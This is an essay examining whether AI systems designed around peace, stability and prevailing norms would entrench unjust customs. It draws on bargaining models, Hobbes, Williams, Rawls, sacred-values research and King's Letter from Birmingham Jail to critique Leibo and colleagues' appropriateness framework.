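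Without taboos, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on pink berries they did, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. For a while, populations that also had the silly rule did best of all. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with both rules to 15 with only the useful one. Those with both earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth doesn't survive a correction for making ten comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that a second taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing, and that better enforcement then taught everyone to avoid the poison sooner.

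*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had earlier reached a related conclusion with a formal model, in which groups with more silly rules do better if the rules are no burden to follow. Both results mildly support Leibo and colleagues, since they suggest that arbitrary norms can be worth having. But the agents in the berry experiment also learned to avoid the harmless berry and to punish others for eating it, only because the experimenters had marked it as taboo.

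In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues cite the berry experiment to support their admission that appropriateness can stabilize bad behaviour, but it supports this only in part. The silly rule was a nuisance at worst, and the experimenters both chose the taboos and paid the agents to enforce them. They showed that agents can learn to enforce a rule without any idea of what it is for, but not that a society would keep a rule that seriously hurt its members.

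### A takes 6, B takes 4

Unequal norms can persist even without punishment. Suppose members of two groups, A and B, meet in pairs to divide 10 coins. Each person demands 4, 5 or 6 coins. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The table gives A's share first, then B's.

| | B demands 4 | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
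| A demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| A demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose the custom is for A to take 6 coins and B to take 4. A member of B who asks for 5 gets nothing, since the person from A still demands 6. A member of A who asks for only 5 gets one coin less. Neither can gain by acting alone, so the custom continues even if everyone in B resents it.

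Things change if enough members of B hold out together. Let $q$ be the share of B who demand 5. A member of A who demands 6 now gets $6(1-q)$ on average, while one who demands 5 is sure of getting 5. Lowering the demand pays when

$$5 > 6(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

In a village with 60 members of B, at least 11 would have to hold out for 5. At the threshold, if everyone in A still demands 6, one bargain in six fails. Those who hold out get nothing until members of A start to lower their demands, while neighbours who keep asking for 4 still get it. A selfish member of B would do better by asking for 5 only once more than four in five members of A have lowered their demands.

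The equal split enforces itself in the same way. If everyone demands 5, nobody gains by asking for more or less. If a share $r$ of the other side starts demanding 6, a person who sticks to 5 gets $5(1-r)$ on average, while a person who gives in and asks for 4 always gets 4. Giving in is the better choice once $r$ is greater than one in five. This makes the equal split slightly harder to upset than the unequal one, where the threshold is one in six. But an observer who saw only that a custom had lasted for generations without quarrels could not tell which of the two it was.

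The example simplifies a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. Their simulated agents demanded 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each agent remembered its recent opponents' demands and usually made the demand that would get it the most pie against them, but occasionally chose at random. The researchers then gave half the agents a dark tag and half a light one, regardless of ability. Agents could remember how opponents of each colour had behaved.

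In one run with 50 agents of each colour, all the agents ended up sharing equally. In another, which differed only in its random starting conditions, agents shared equally with their own colour, but when the colours met, dark agents took 70 and light agents got 30. This pattern emerged after only 225 periods, although no agent was prejudiced or had power over another. Light agents had learned to expect high demands, so it made sense for them to ask for little, and dark agents had learned that they could ask for a lot.

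More encouragingly, Axtell and colleagues also proved that if agents have long enough memories and make few random choices, the population will spend most of its time at or near the equal split in the very long run. But that can be longer than any society lasts. They tried to measure how long it takes to escape from a class structure, but even with only 10 agents of each colour, escapes were too rare to study systematically. By contrast, a society in a "fractious" state, where people keep making incompatible demands and waste much of the pie, could reach the equal split in about a thousand periods under favourable conditions. In this model, constant disputes are much easier to get rid of than classes. Poza (2011) later replicated the model in detail in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*.

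In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explored many models of this sort and concluded that unequal norms need very little to get started. Her later survey, *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), lists three conditions: people recognize social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them. Differences in power make the inequality worse. A group that can live comfortably without a deal loses less when bargaining fails, so it is slower to settle for a low demand and tends to get the larger share. A minority can lose out just by being small, because its members meet the majority more often than the majority meets them. They therefore learn faster, and often learn to make the safer, lower demand.

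These models can't show that any actual inequality arose this way. The reviewer of O'Connor's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls them "how possibly" arguments and considers the objection that they leave out the violence, terror and greed that helped to create real systems of oppression. That objection matters a lot for explaining history but less here, because the models already show that inequality can be stable without violence, and adding violence would hardly make a norm's persistence better evidence that it is fair.

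### Counting failed bargains

According to O'Connor, moral education and anti-bias training may do little against a self-enforcing unequal norm. The people who get less are already making their best available choice, and persuading them that the norm is unfair doesn't change what they would get by demanding more. For the norm to change, a significant number of people have to act differently, which may be why social change so often involves protest and resistance.

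A mediator whose only aim was to minimize failed bargains would see nothing to fix under the custom of 6 and 4, because no bargains fail. If some members of B started asking for 5, bargains would begin to fail, and the obvious remedy would be to tell them to go back to asking for 4. Taking a longer view wouldn't change this, because the equal split, once established, would also produce no failed bargains. The mediator would therefore count the failures during the transition as a loss with no later gain to offset it.

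A mediator could ask A to give way instead. If members of A lowered their demands to 5 first, no bargain would fail, and those in B could then raise theirs. The aim of avoiding failures allows this but gives no reason for it while the old custom is running smoothly, and nobody in A has a selfish reason to go first. The only change that B can start on its own involves failed bargains, and the mediator counts every one of them as a harm.

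Leibo and colleagues don't propose a rule like this, and their idea of flourishing includes adaptation as well as peace. The example shows what could go wrong if designers measured an AI system's success by how little conflict followed from it. It also shows how a system could preserve a norm merely by following it. Suppose members of B let AI assistants bargain for them, and the assistants follow precedent and always ask for 4. If five in six members of B use one, the rest can't push A past the threshold even if they all hold out.

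Continual adaptation is meant to keep AI systems from getting stuck in this way. Members of B who complained about the custom might change what the assistants learn before any bargain failed, since complaints count as sanctions in the theory. But members of A would presumably express their approval of the custom at the same time, and there is a long record of people following it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related problem with robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories only ten years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since given up, and a robot that can't discard those ideas quickly may help to preserve them.

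### Leaving and competing

Leibo and colleagues answer the worry about bad norms by arguing that no single norm has to govern everybody. If firms and communities are safe from predation by one another, they can try different norms in parallel. A norm that fails does only local damage, and other groups can voluntarily adopt one that succeeds. Polycentric governance would give AI systems the same variety. People who dislike the norms in one place could go elsewhere, and places with bad norms would have to improve or lose their members.

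Fowler (2004), in *Altruistic Punishment and the Origin of Cooperation*, provides some mathematical support. In his model, people can contribute to a public good at a cost of $c$, enjoy it without contributing, or stay out altogether and receive a fixed payoff of $\sigma$. Without punishment the population goes round in circles. Contributors do well until free riders exploit them, the public good collapses, people drop out, and then it becomes worthwhile to contribute again. Fowler then adds people who contribute and also punish both free riders and, more lightly, contributors who don't punish. Once they take over, the population is stable, provided that the punishment outweighs the cost of contributing and that

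$$b - c > \sigma$$

where $b$ is the benefit from the public good when everyone contributes. The group's benefit, which was missing from Boyd and Richerson's reasoning, now matters. Fowler concludes that when people are free to stay out, punishment can't enforce just anything, because a norm has to leave people better off than they would be without it.

That limits bad norms, but not by much. Members of B who get 4 from each bargain will stay as long as they would get less than 4 by refusing to deal with A. The freedom to leave protects them from getting 1 or 2, but doesn't raise their share to 5. The limit also depends on how people punish. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, allowed free riders to punish contributors as well, and found that such punishment often spreads even when people can opt out.

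Competition between groups could eliminate bad norms even if nobody moved. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, think large-scale cooperation developed this way. Punishment can sustain different norms in different groups. Groups whose norms help them prosper then tend to replace the others or be copied by them. Leibo and colleagues similarly suggest that cultural evolution has favoured norms that make people curb their selfishness. This may well explain why so many norms support cooperation, even though punishment could sustain any norm.

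But such competition favours whatever makes a group succeed as a whole. Two villages that divide 10 coins in every bargain are equally rich, whether they divide them 5 and 5 or 6 and 4. Either would probably outcompete a village where people never agree, so competition would favour orderly norms over disorder without favouring the fair split over the unfair one. It needn't favour peace between groups either. The Turkana norm of bravery helps raiding parties succeed at the expense of their neighbours.

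A member of B might therefore do better to look for a village with the equal split. The economist Charles Tiebout published the classic version of this idea in 1956. In his model, people choose a town for its taxes and services, as they would choose a shop. The model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and don't have to live near a job because their income comes from dividends. Leibo and colleagues discuss Tiebout's model in the 2024 paper and doubt that moving is easy enough in practice.

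How much people give up by moving makes a big difference in the bargaining example. A member of B gains only one coin per bargain by going to the fairer village, so moving is worthwhile only if everything the person gives up, including friends and customers, is worth fewer coins than the number of bargains they expect to make there. If the loss is small, A may have to offer 5 to keep its trading partners, which would also benefit those who stay. If the loss is large, the custom of 6 and 4 is quite safe.

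Moving also doesn't help if the next village distinguishes between A and B in the same way. O'Connor discusses models by Popa and colleagues in which people can switch categories instead of moving. Unequal norms can't last when anyone can switch, because people who get the smaller share join the group that gets the larger one. But the better-off group then has a reason to adopt markers that set it apart and make the norm harder to escape. Bright and colleagues, whose work O'Connor also describes, found that powerful groups learn to pay attention to markers that are easy to recognize and hard to change, which they think helps to explain why race has so often been a basis for oppression.

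Leibo and colleagues introduce their framework with the sort of case where leaving is easiest. Someone who dislikes the jokes in a comedy-writing app can delete it and try another, and competition may work well there. Leaving is much harder for someone who dislikes the norms followed by the AI systems of their employer, welfare office or country.

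## Is peace neutral because every other value depends on it?

Leibo and colleagues' main reason for letting peace guide the design of AI, even when it competes with other goods, is that stable coexistence is a precondition for flourishing. They say this in a parenthesis in the quilt paper and explain later that people who keep to shared norms get into fewer conflicts and settle the rest more quickly, which leaves them with more resources and energy for innovation.

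A defender could turn this into a more ambitious argument. Fairness, liberty, religious devotion and scientific research all tend to go badly in a civil war. So whatever people want, they first need order (the absence of violent conflict, and institutions that can prevent it), and a developer who designs AI to protect order hasn't taken a side. If this argument works, step 5 of the reconstructed argument is still a value premise, but a harmless one, because anyone with any values has reason to accept it.

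### From Hobbes to Williams

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote around the time of the English Civil War. He imagined people living without any power strong enough to keep them in check. Nobody would farm or build, because nobody could count on keeping the results, and there would be no arts, letters or navigation. Everyone would live in constant fear of violent death. A Catholic and a Protestant could disagree about God and still both see reason to avoid such a life.

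Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign and accept almost anything it did, short of trying to kill them. He also thought that nobody should divide the sovereign's powers, because rival authorities would end up fighting. This makes it hard to use him to defend the appropriateness framework, whose fourth principle is polycentric governance. Leibo and colleagues start, as Hobbes does, from the need to prevent violence, yet they recommend nearly opposite institutions. Part of the disagreement is factual, about whether divided authority leads to war. But anyone who prefers polycentric governance partly because it leaves people freer is relying on the value of freedom as well as the need for order.

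The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepts Hobbes's starting point but rejects most of his conclusion. He says the "first" political question is how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation" (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). It comes first because people have to solve it before they can solve, or even ask, any other political question. They also have to keep solving it, since circumstances change. Hobbes, as Williams reads him, thought the problem so demanding that its solution also settled the rest of the political arrangements. Williams thinks several arrangements might solve it, but only some of them might be legitimate. In his view, a state must keep order to be legitimate, but it must also do more than that.

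John Gray, another British philosopher and one of the best-known defenders of peaceful coexistence, took a position very close to the one in the quilt paper. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that people with conflicting ways of life don't need common values to live together in peace, only common institutions. He called this ideal "modus vivendi", which usually means a settlement that parties accept because it suits their interests or avoids conflict, without agreeing that it is just. But Gray denied that modus vivendi serves any supreme good, even peace. He thought coexistence was worth pursuing because nearly every way of life has interests that it serves.

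### What rulers owe the people they rule

Williams asks for more than order because people can come to fear the state itself. Even Hobbes didn't accept a reign of terror as a solution, since the state was supposed to save people from terror. Williams therefore holds that a legitimate state has to justify its power to everyone it claims authority over. He calls this the basic legitimation demand.

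Williams's example of people who received no justification at all is the Helots, whom the citizens of ancient Sparta openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war against them on taking office, so a Helot revolt was simply an attempt to fight back. Most rulers instead tell the people at the bottom that it would be wrong to resist, and in his view this claim creates the demand for justification. Officials who say this to people with virtually no protection against either the officials or other subjects can't explain why those people shouldn't revolt.

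A power doesn't meet the demand by being stronger, because might does not imply right. People's acceptance doesn't meet it either if the power itself produced that acceptance. Williams admits it is hard to say exactly when power has "produced" acceptance, though some cases are blatant.

The chatbot that changes the subject whenever politics comes up may be one of them. Continual adaptation wouldn't help much here. Where criticising the government is dangerous, few users will complain that a chatbot avoids politics, and their silence is poor evidence that they accept this. Williams also thinks that liberals recognise free speech first of all because people need to know whether the state is meeting the demand. A chatbot that steers everyone away from politics makes that harder to find out. So a developer who adopted Williams's version of the argument would have some reason to side with the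 dissident, at least if the resulting unrest were unlikely to destroy order.

Philosophers disagree about whether the legitimation demand is itself a moral premise. Williams replies that, if it is, it doesn't come from a morality prior to politics, since politics exists to replace the situation in which some people terrorize others. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall, 2015) defends him against critics who think he tacitly brings in moral claims. *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics* (Voinea, 2016) answers the narrower objection that the demand presupposes the equal worth of persons. Both may well be right about how to read Williams, but this doesn't help to present peace as neutral, because the demand rules out some peaceful orders. A government that had frightened a minority into submission might go decades without violent conflict and still fail to meet the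 demand.

Williams also needs history to get from the demand to the institutions he favours. He thinks that only a liberal state can meet it "now and around here", partly because people can now see that the old justifications for hierarchies of race and gender were false. He thinks it would be silly to call every non-liberal state of the past illegitimate. Leibo and colleagues might welcome this dependence on context, but they list legitimacy, coercion, self-interest and inertia side by side as things that can keep a society stable. Williams would ask what justification the people who lose out had received. Inertia alone fails this test because it isn't a justification, but some coercion passes. When the federal government enforced desegregation, it could give those who resisted a better reason than its ability to send troops.

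### Stability for the right reasons

The philosopher John Rawls worked on nearly the same problem as Leibo and colleagues, which is how people who will never agree about religion and morality can share institutions. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that a political settlement resting only on the interests of individuals or groups can't be stable. He called such a settlement "a mere modus vivendi", dependent on a lucky combination of circumstances. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both sides thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and repress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, toleration would end once one side became strong enough to defeat the other.

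Rawls hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies each have their own reasons to support the same conception of justice. He later called the result "stability for the right reasons". Citizens would keep to the arrangement because they thought it was just, and would still do so if the balance of power shifted in their favour.

Rawls is making both a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim, that settlements based on interests don't last, seems too strong. The custom of A taking 6 coins and B taking 4 lasts as long as nobody can gain by breaking it, whatever anyone thinks about its justice. Williams points out that whether citizens' moral psychology keeps a society stable is an empirical question for history or political sociology. He also objects to calling a modus vivendi "mere", since people who have one are already lucky.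 The moral claim is that a peace people uphold out of fairness is better than one they uphold because they are stuck with it. Leibo and colleagues don't require people to uphold peace out of fairness, since they say a society can function even when many people only behave as if they agree with its rules.

Three of Rawls's critics raised objections that also apply to the appropriateness framework. Rawls had tried to recommend his conception of justice without claiming that it was true, to stay out of the disputes that divided citizens. Joseph Raz replied in "Facing Diversity" (1990) that anyone who recommends a theory of justice for a society is recommending it as a just theory. If its merit is supposed to be that it can win a consensus and so keep society stable and united, then "consensus-based stability and unity are the values" on which it depends. Siscoe and Schaefer quote this passage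 in *Incoherent but Reasonable* but disagree with Raz about truth. They argue that Rawls needs only reasonable citizens, who are willing to offer and keep fair terms and to tolerate other views, and that such citizens can cooperate even if their theories of truth are incoherent.

This defence might appeal to Leibo and colleagues, who are pragmatists and see little need for timeless truths. But it addresses only half of Raz's objection. Someone who stops calling a theory "true" can still recommend it because it produces unity, and that gives people a reason to adopt it only if unity is worth having.

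David Estlund, whom Siscoe and Schaefer also discuss, raises a related objection. Rawls wanted principles that all reasonable people could accept, and Estlund asked why acceptance by this group should matter more than acceptance by all redheads, or by the Branch Davidian cult. The same question arises if someone says that AI should follow rules acceptable to everybody who is willing to live in peace. A good answer is that people outside this group are ready to kill over their differences and shouldn't get a veto, but that answer relies on a moral judgment.

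Jean Hampton raised a different difficulty in "Should Political Philosophy Be Done without Metaphysics?" (1989). She agreed that political philosophers should sometimes aim at agreement instead of truth. However, she thought that doing philosophy at all commits them to pursuing freedom and equal respect for everyone, and that this pursuit may fail to produce a consensus or may even undermine one. For example, if everyone in a village accepts a caste system, a philosopher who persuades the people at the bottom that they deserve equal respect makes the village less united.

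If Raz is right, unity is one value among others, and if Hampton is right, a theorist may already hold values that conflict with it. Leibo and colleagues seem to hold such values. They worry about coercion and about women who get stuck with unrewarded tasks, and acting on either concern could disturb an arrangement that was keeping the peace.

### How much a precondition counts for

Raz's objection shows that peace is a value, but a defender can still claim that peace comes first because the other values depend on it. That dependence shows that we need enough peace, but not that more peace is always better than what we would give up for it. Similarly, people can't do much without sleep, but nobody concludes that another hour in bed is always better than whatever else they would do with the hour.

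Suppose a government is choosing between two ways of setting up the AI systems in its courts, schools and welfare offices. In the table, stability is the chance that the country gets through the next ten years without serious political violence. Justice is a score between 0 and 1 for how fair people's outcomes are if the country avoids that violence. The numbers are invented.

| | Stability | Justice |
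|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Option 2 | 0.90 | 0.7 |

The government could treat stability as a precondition by setting a threshold. If it requires a stability of at least 0.85 and then picks the fairest option that passes, it will choose option 2. If it instead ranks the options by stability and considers justice only to break ties, it will choose option 1, and would do so even if option 2 had a stability of 0.9499 and perfect justice.

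The government might instead give stability a weight of $w$ and justice a weight of $1-w$, and add them up. Option 1 then wins if

$$0.95w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.90w + 0.7(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $0.45w > 0.4$, or $w > 0.89$ approximately. In other words, the government would have to think that a point of stability is worth more than eight points of justice. It may have reasons for thinking so, but "justice requires stability" isn't one of them, since the government could believe this and choose any weight it liked.

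The precondition claim, taken literally, suggests multiplying instead of adding. If serious violence means that people get no justice at all, then the amount of justice they can expect is the chance of peace times the justice score:

$$0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.285 \qquad\qquad 0.90 \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

Option 2 comes out more than twice as good. Option 1 would be better only if option 2's stability fell below about 0.41. So even someone who values peace only because they think justice is worthless without it should often accept a somewhat higher risk of violence for a much fairer society.

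One might object that this treats a civil war as nothing worse than a loss of justice, when it also kills people. That is a fair complaint. Let $D$ be how bad the violence is in itself, on a scale where going from no justice to full justice is worth 1. Option 1 is then better if

$$0.285 - 0.05D > 0.63 - 0.10D, \quad \text{that is, if } D > 6.9$$

Someone could reasonably think that a civil war is seven times as bad as full justice is good, and they would have a decent case for option 1. But this case rests on how terrible war is, not on other values depending on peace. People who disagree about how much injustice is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of war disagree about values.

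Setting the threshold involves a value judgment too. At 0.85 both options pass, while at 0.92 only option 1 does. The defender could say that nobody knows where a society starts to fall apart, and that rebuilding one is very hard, so the threshold should include a generous safety margin. This seems sensible to me, and engineers do the same with bridges. But a safety margin is still part of a threshold, and the government should compare the options above it on other grounds.

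Another problem with the idea that dependence creates priority is that dependence can run in both directions. If Rawls is even partly right, a peace that people think is unjust is liable to break down when the balance of power shifts, so lasting peace depends to some extent on justice. Justice would then rank above peace for the same reason that peace is supposed to rank above justice. They can't each outrank the other, so being a precondition for something can't be enough to outrank it.

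### Sacred values and offers of peace

The order-first argument also depends on the premise that peace serves whatever people happen to want. Leibo and colleagues accept this premise but cite evidence against it elsewhere in their argument. When they argue that even the goal of preventing human extinction requires choices between values, they note that many cultures put sacred values above survival and cite an experimental study of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

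In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Participants responded to hypothetical peace deals that required a concession they opposed. For example, settlers considered a deal in which Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, and refugees considered one in which Palestinians would give up their right to return to their former homes in Israel.

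Some participants, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, rejected any compromise on an issue in exchange for peace, however great the benefit to their people. This was the position of 46 per cent of settlers on giving up land, 54 per cent of students on both Jerusalem and the right of return, and about 80 per cent of refugees on the right of return.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of each deal. A third read the basic deal. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, such as a US promise to pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. The remaining third read a version in which the other side made a symbolic sacrifice. For example, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return in a deal that already said Israel would not absorb any refugees.

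The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal. The symbolic sacrifice reduced absolutists' outrage in all three groups. It cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter among settlers, and roughly halved the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. It didn't make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so they don't seem to have softened because they expected more peace.

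In two of the six experiments, the added benefit was peace itself. One group of settlers read that Israelis would live "in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism", and one group of refugees read a similar promise about Israeli violence. Absolutists still reacted badly. This is a direct test of whether people treat peace as what everything else depends on, and many participants did not.

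The study's deals were hypothetical, and being angry about an offer isn't the same as preferring war. Every version was already a peace deal, so the extra sentence mostly emphasised the benefits of peace, and it also mentioned prosperity. All the participants belonged to groups at the centre of one unusually bitter conflict, so the study doesn't show how common absolutists are elsewhere. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* also links support for violence more closely to people's sense of justice and meaning than to practical gains, but its participants were young Israeli Jews. In a later review, Ginges and Atran conclude that people act on principles instead of prospects when the two conflict, though usually only a small part of a population goes on to commit violence.

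Hobbes remarks in *Leviathan* that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged, and he made it a law of nature that nobody should show contempt for anybody else. He thought that people who put honour or doctrine before peace were making a terrible mistake. He may have been right, but anyone who tells them so is taking a side in a dispute about what matters most.

The defender can reply that absolutists need order too. A settler who believes that God gave the Jewish people the land can hardly live on it in the middle of a war, and so has a reason to want peace. But that isn't a reason to give up the land for peace, because the settler needs peace in order to live on the land. The order-first argument is weakest in cases like this, which are also the cases where people are most likely to fight.

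The argument works better as a case for a minimum of peace. Nearly everybody has reason to avoid a general collapse into violence, including most people who would put other things before peace in a particular dispute. A developer can give this reason for refusing to let a chatbot help organise a massacre, and can expect people of almost any religion or politics to accept it. The same reason doesn't justify stopping the dissident's chatbot from discussing politics on the grounds that the conversation might lead to a demonstration.

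## Who bears the cost when avoiding conflict comes first?

In the spring of 1963, civil rights campaigners in Birmingham, Alabama, organized marches, sit-ins and boycotts against racial segregation. A judge issued a blanket injunction against these activities, but the organizers announced they would protest anyway, as The Mendocino Voice (2021) recounts. Police arrested Martin Luther King Jr. on Good Friday. In jail he read a newspaper statement in which eight white clergymen criticized the campaign. The Gospel Coalition's *An Annotated Guide to Martin Luther King's Letter from Birmingham Jail* describes the clergymen as moderates, not segregationists. They favoured negotiation and the courts over public protest, and they questioned the campaign's timing.

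Their advice amounts to managing a conflict through existing institutions. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied by accusing white moderates of preferring a negative peace, "the absence of tension", to a positive peace, "the presence of justice". In the same passage (reprinted by House Divided), he objected to people who believe they can "set the timetable for another man's freedom". The campaigners had already tried negotiating. They had called off demonstrations in return for a promise from Birmingham's merchants to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores, but most of the signs stayed up. King concluded that the merchants would negotiate seriously only under pressure.

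The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung gave the two terms more exact meanings in "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969). He counted as violence any avoidable gap between the lives people have and the lives they could have had. A death from tuberculosis today is violence if the medicine exists and the patient can't get it, but the same death in the eighteenth century wasn't, because nobody could have prevented it. Personal violence has a culprit, such as a man who beats his wife. Structural violence comes from the way a society distributes power and resources, and may have no particular culprit. Negative peace is the absence of personal violence, and positive peace is the absence of both kinds.

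The economist Kenneth Boulding later objected that poverty and war have different causes, and that calling both "violence" obscures this. That seems a fair complaint about the word, but the distinction still holds, because a society can be free of fighting and yet unjust, whether or not we call the injustice violent.

A segregated lunch counter stays calm as long as Black customers stay away. The calm depends on them going without lunch every day, but nobody records this as a conflict. A sit-in is a single visible event that disturbs everyone in the room. If we count only disturbances, the sit-in looks like the problem, just as the villagers who started asking for 5 coins looked like the cause of the failed bargains.

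Disadvantaged people also often have the most to fear from disorder. When white supremacists answered the Birmingham campaign with bombs, the victims were Black. Negative peace therefore matters to disadvantaged people as well as to the comfortable. But the people who recommend calm are usually not the ones who suffer for it, and King complained that they were deciding for those who did.

### Three cases

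Three hypothetical AI systems, each devoted to one kind of stability, illustrate the difference this makes. One prevents violence, another preserves institutions, and the third follows prevailing norms. Leibo and colleagues don't propose any of them, and their framework mixes all three aims with others. The table roughly shows how each system would handle three cases.

| | Prevents violence | Preserves institutions | Follows prevailing norms |
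|---|---|---|---|
| A discriminatory norm that most people accept | Leaves it alone while things are calm | Does whatever the law says | Complies with it |
| A disruptive but non-violent protest against it | Discourages it if opponents may turn violent | Recommends going to court | Discourages it, or helps if it follows the protesters' norms |
| An extremist forum's Holocaust-denying chatbot | Allows it unless it seems likely to cause attacks | Allows it in some countries and not others | Allows it by the forum's norms, refuses by those of wider society |

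In 1914, Louisville, Kentucky, banned Black people from moving onto blocks where most residents were white, and white people from moving onto mostly Black blocks. According to its title, the ordinance was meant "to prevent conflict and ill-feeling" between the races and to preserve the public peace. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1917, mainly because it interfered with people's right to sell their property.

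Suppose a town today follows the same housing pattern by custom, most residents accept it, and a letting agency uses a chatbot to recommend homes. A chatbot built to prevent violence might predict that neighbours would harass a minority family on a majority street and recommend a home elsewhere, by the same reasoning as the ordinance. One built to preserve institutions would refuse to discriminate in a country with a fair-housing law, but in Louisville in 1915 it would have enforced the ordinance. One built to follow prevailing norms would recommend homes according to the custom, because most residents accept it.

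Learning from feedback might not help, because the majority's approval could drown out the minority's complaints. Leibo and colleagues propose some protections in the 2024 paper. They want developers to keep monitoring systems for bias after release, and they think communities that fail to police harmful discrimination won't attract many new users.

Leibo and colleagues' concern about alienating the groups that lose out also gives the agency a reason to care about minority tenants, but a rather weak one if those tenants have nowhere else to go and will keep paying rent. Competition may not help them either. In the app market that Leibo and colleagues imagine, users sort themselves into fairly homogeneous groups, so each app can suit its own audience. That is harmless for comedy apps, but in housing, sorting people into homogeneous groups is what the discriminatory norm already does.

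Some of the evidence in the 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues is more favourable to their approach. They cite research showing that both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Automated systems also give high toxicity scores to drag queens who insult each other in fun. Here, a moderator trying to avoid offence harms a minority by applying the majority's idea of what is offensive. Contextual grounding and community customization are sensible remedies. They work for the drag queens, who are talking to each other, but not for the minority family, who are asking to live among people who don't want them.

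Suppose a Birmingham campaigner in April 1963 could have asked an AI system to help plan a march that defied the injunction. The march would have been peaceful, but a system that tried to minimize violence by anyone would also have had to predict how the other side would react, and its prediction would have been alarming. In May the police turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers. Bombs then hit the home of King's brother and the motel where the campaign's leaders had been staying, and a riot followed. So the system would probably have advised against the march.

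King answered that blaming peaceful protesters for the violence of others is like blaming a robbery victim for having money. A system that only adds up expected violence can't make this judgment about responsibility. It also gives people an incentive to threaten violence, since a credible threat would lead it to discourage any protest they disliked.

Under the system that preserves institutions, the advice to the campaigners would have been to obey the injunction and challenge it in court, which is more or less what the clergymen advised. That advice would have had a good legal basis. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the marchers' convictions 5–4, ruling that they should have asked a court to lift the injunction before disobeying it. But King had timed the campaign for Easter, when a boycott would cost the stores most, and a court case would have lasted through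 the season. The protesters also didn't reject the legal system as a whole. King thought that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, and that this shows respect for law.

It is less clear what the system that follows prevailing norms would do, because Birmingham had more than one set of norms. A sit-in was outrageous by the norms of the white business district but admirable by those of the churches where the marchers gathered. Community customization counts in the framework's favour here, because it would let the campaigners have their own assistant. Leibo and colleagues also explain in the 2024 paper why protest can succeed. Many people may dislike a norm but keep quiet because speaking out seems too risky. If something shows them that the risk has fallen, some will abandon the norm, and each person who does makes it easier for the next. An AI system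 that talks people out of protesting prevents them from finding out that the risk has fallen.

In May the merchants agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms. The protest led to the kind of negotiated settlement that Leibo and colleagues value, but it did so by increasing conflict first.

In the third case, from the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues imagine an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They ask whether the company that supplies the underlying model should try to stop this, or whether doing so would be an inappropriate use of power. They write that there is "clearly no single answer", since the right response depends on the circumstances and the law. They suggest working with the people affected to draw up a policy that respects niche communities without crossing other groups' red lines, and they expect people to be working on the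 problem for a long time.

The three systems don't settle whether a chatbot should repeat lies to people who already believe them. The system that prevents violence might reasonably predict that this would lead to attacks or that it wouldn't, since that is an empirical question. The one that preserves institutions would refuse in Germany, where publicly denying the Holocaust can be a crime, and allow it in the United States, where the constitution generally protects such speech. For the one that follows prevailing norms, the answer depends on whether it uses the forum's norms or everyone else's. Under the principle of community customization, communities should respect "broader societal constraints", but the principle doesn't specify which ones.

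None of the three systems would refuse for the most obvious reason, which is that the Holocaust happened and denying it insults survivors and the families of the dead. Leibo and colleagues can't easily appeal to the facts, because they treat standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities. They discuss a study in which different groups agreed that chatbots should put factuality first, but suspect the groups agreed less than it seemed, since they would probably have disagreed about which statements were facts. The forum's members might well say they want a factual chatbot too.

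A pragmatist can reply that historians' methods are much better than the forum's for finding out what happened. This is a good reply, but it justifies overriding the forum's wishes only if finding out what happened is important enough. So the decision has to rest partly on the value of truthfulness. It also matters who is harmed. Most of the people the chatbot insults are outside the forum, so they have no say in how the forum customizes it.

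### The atrocity objection

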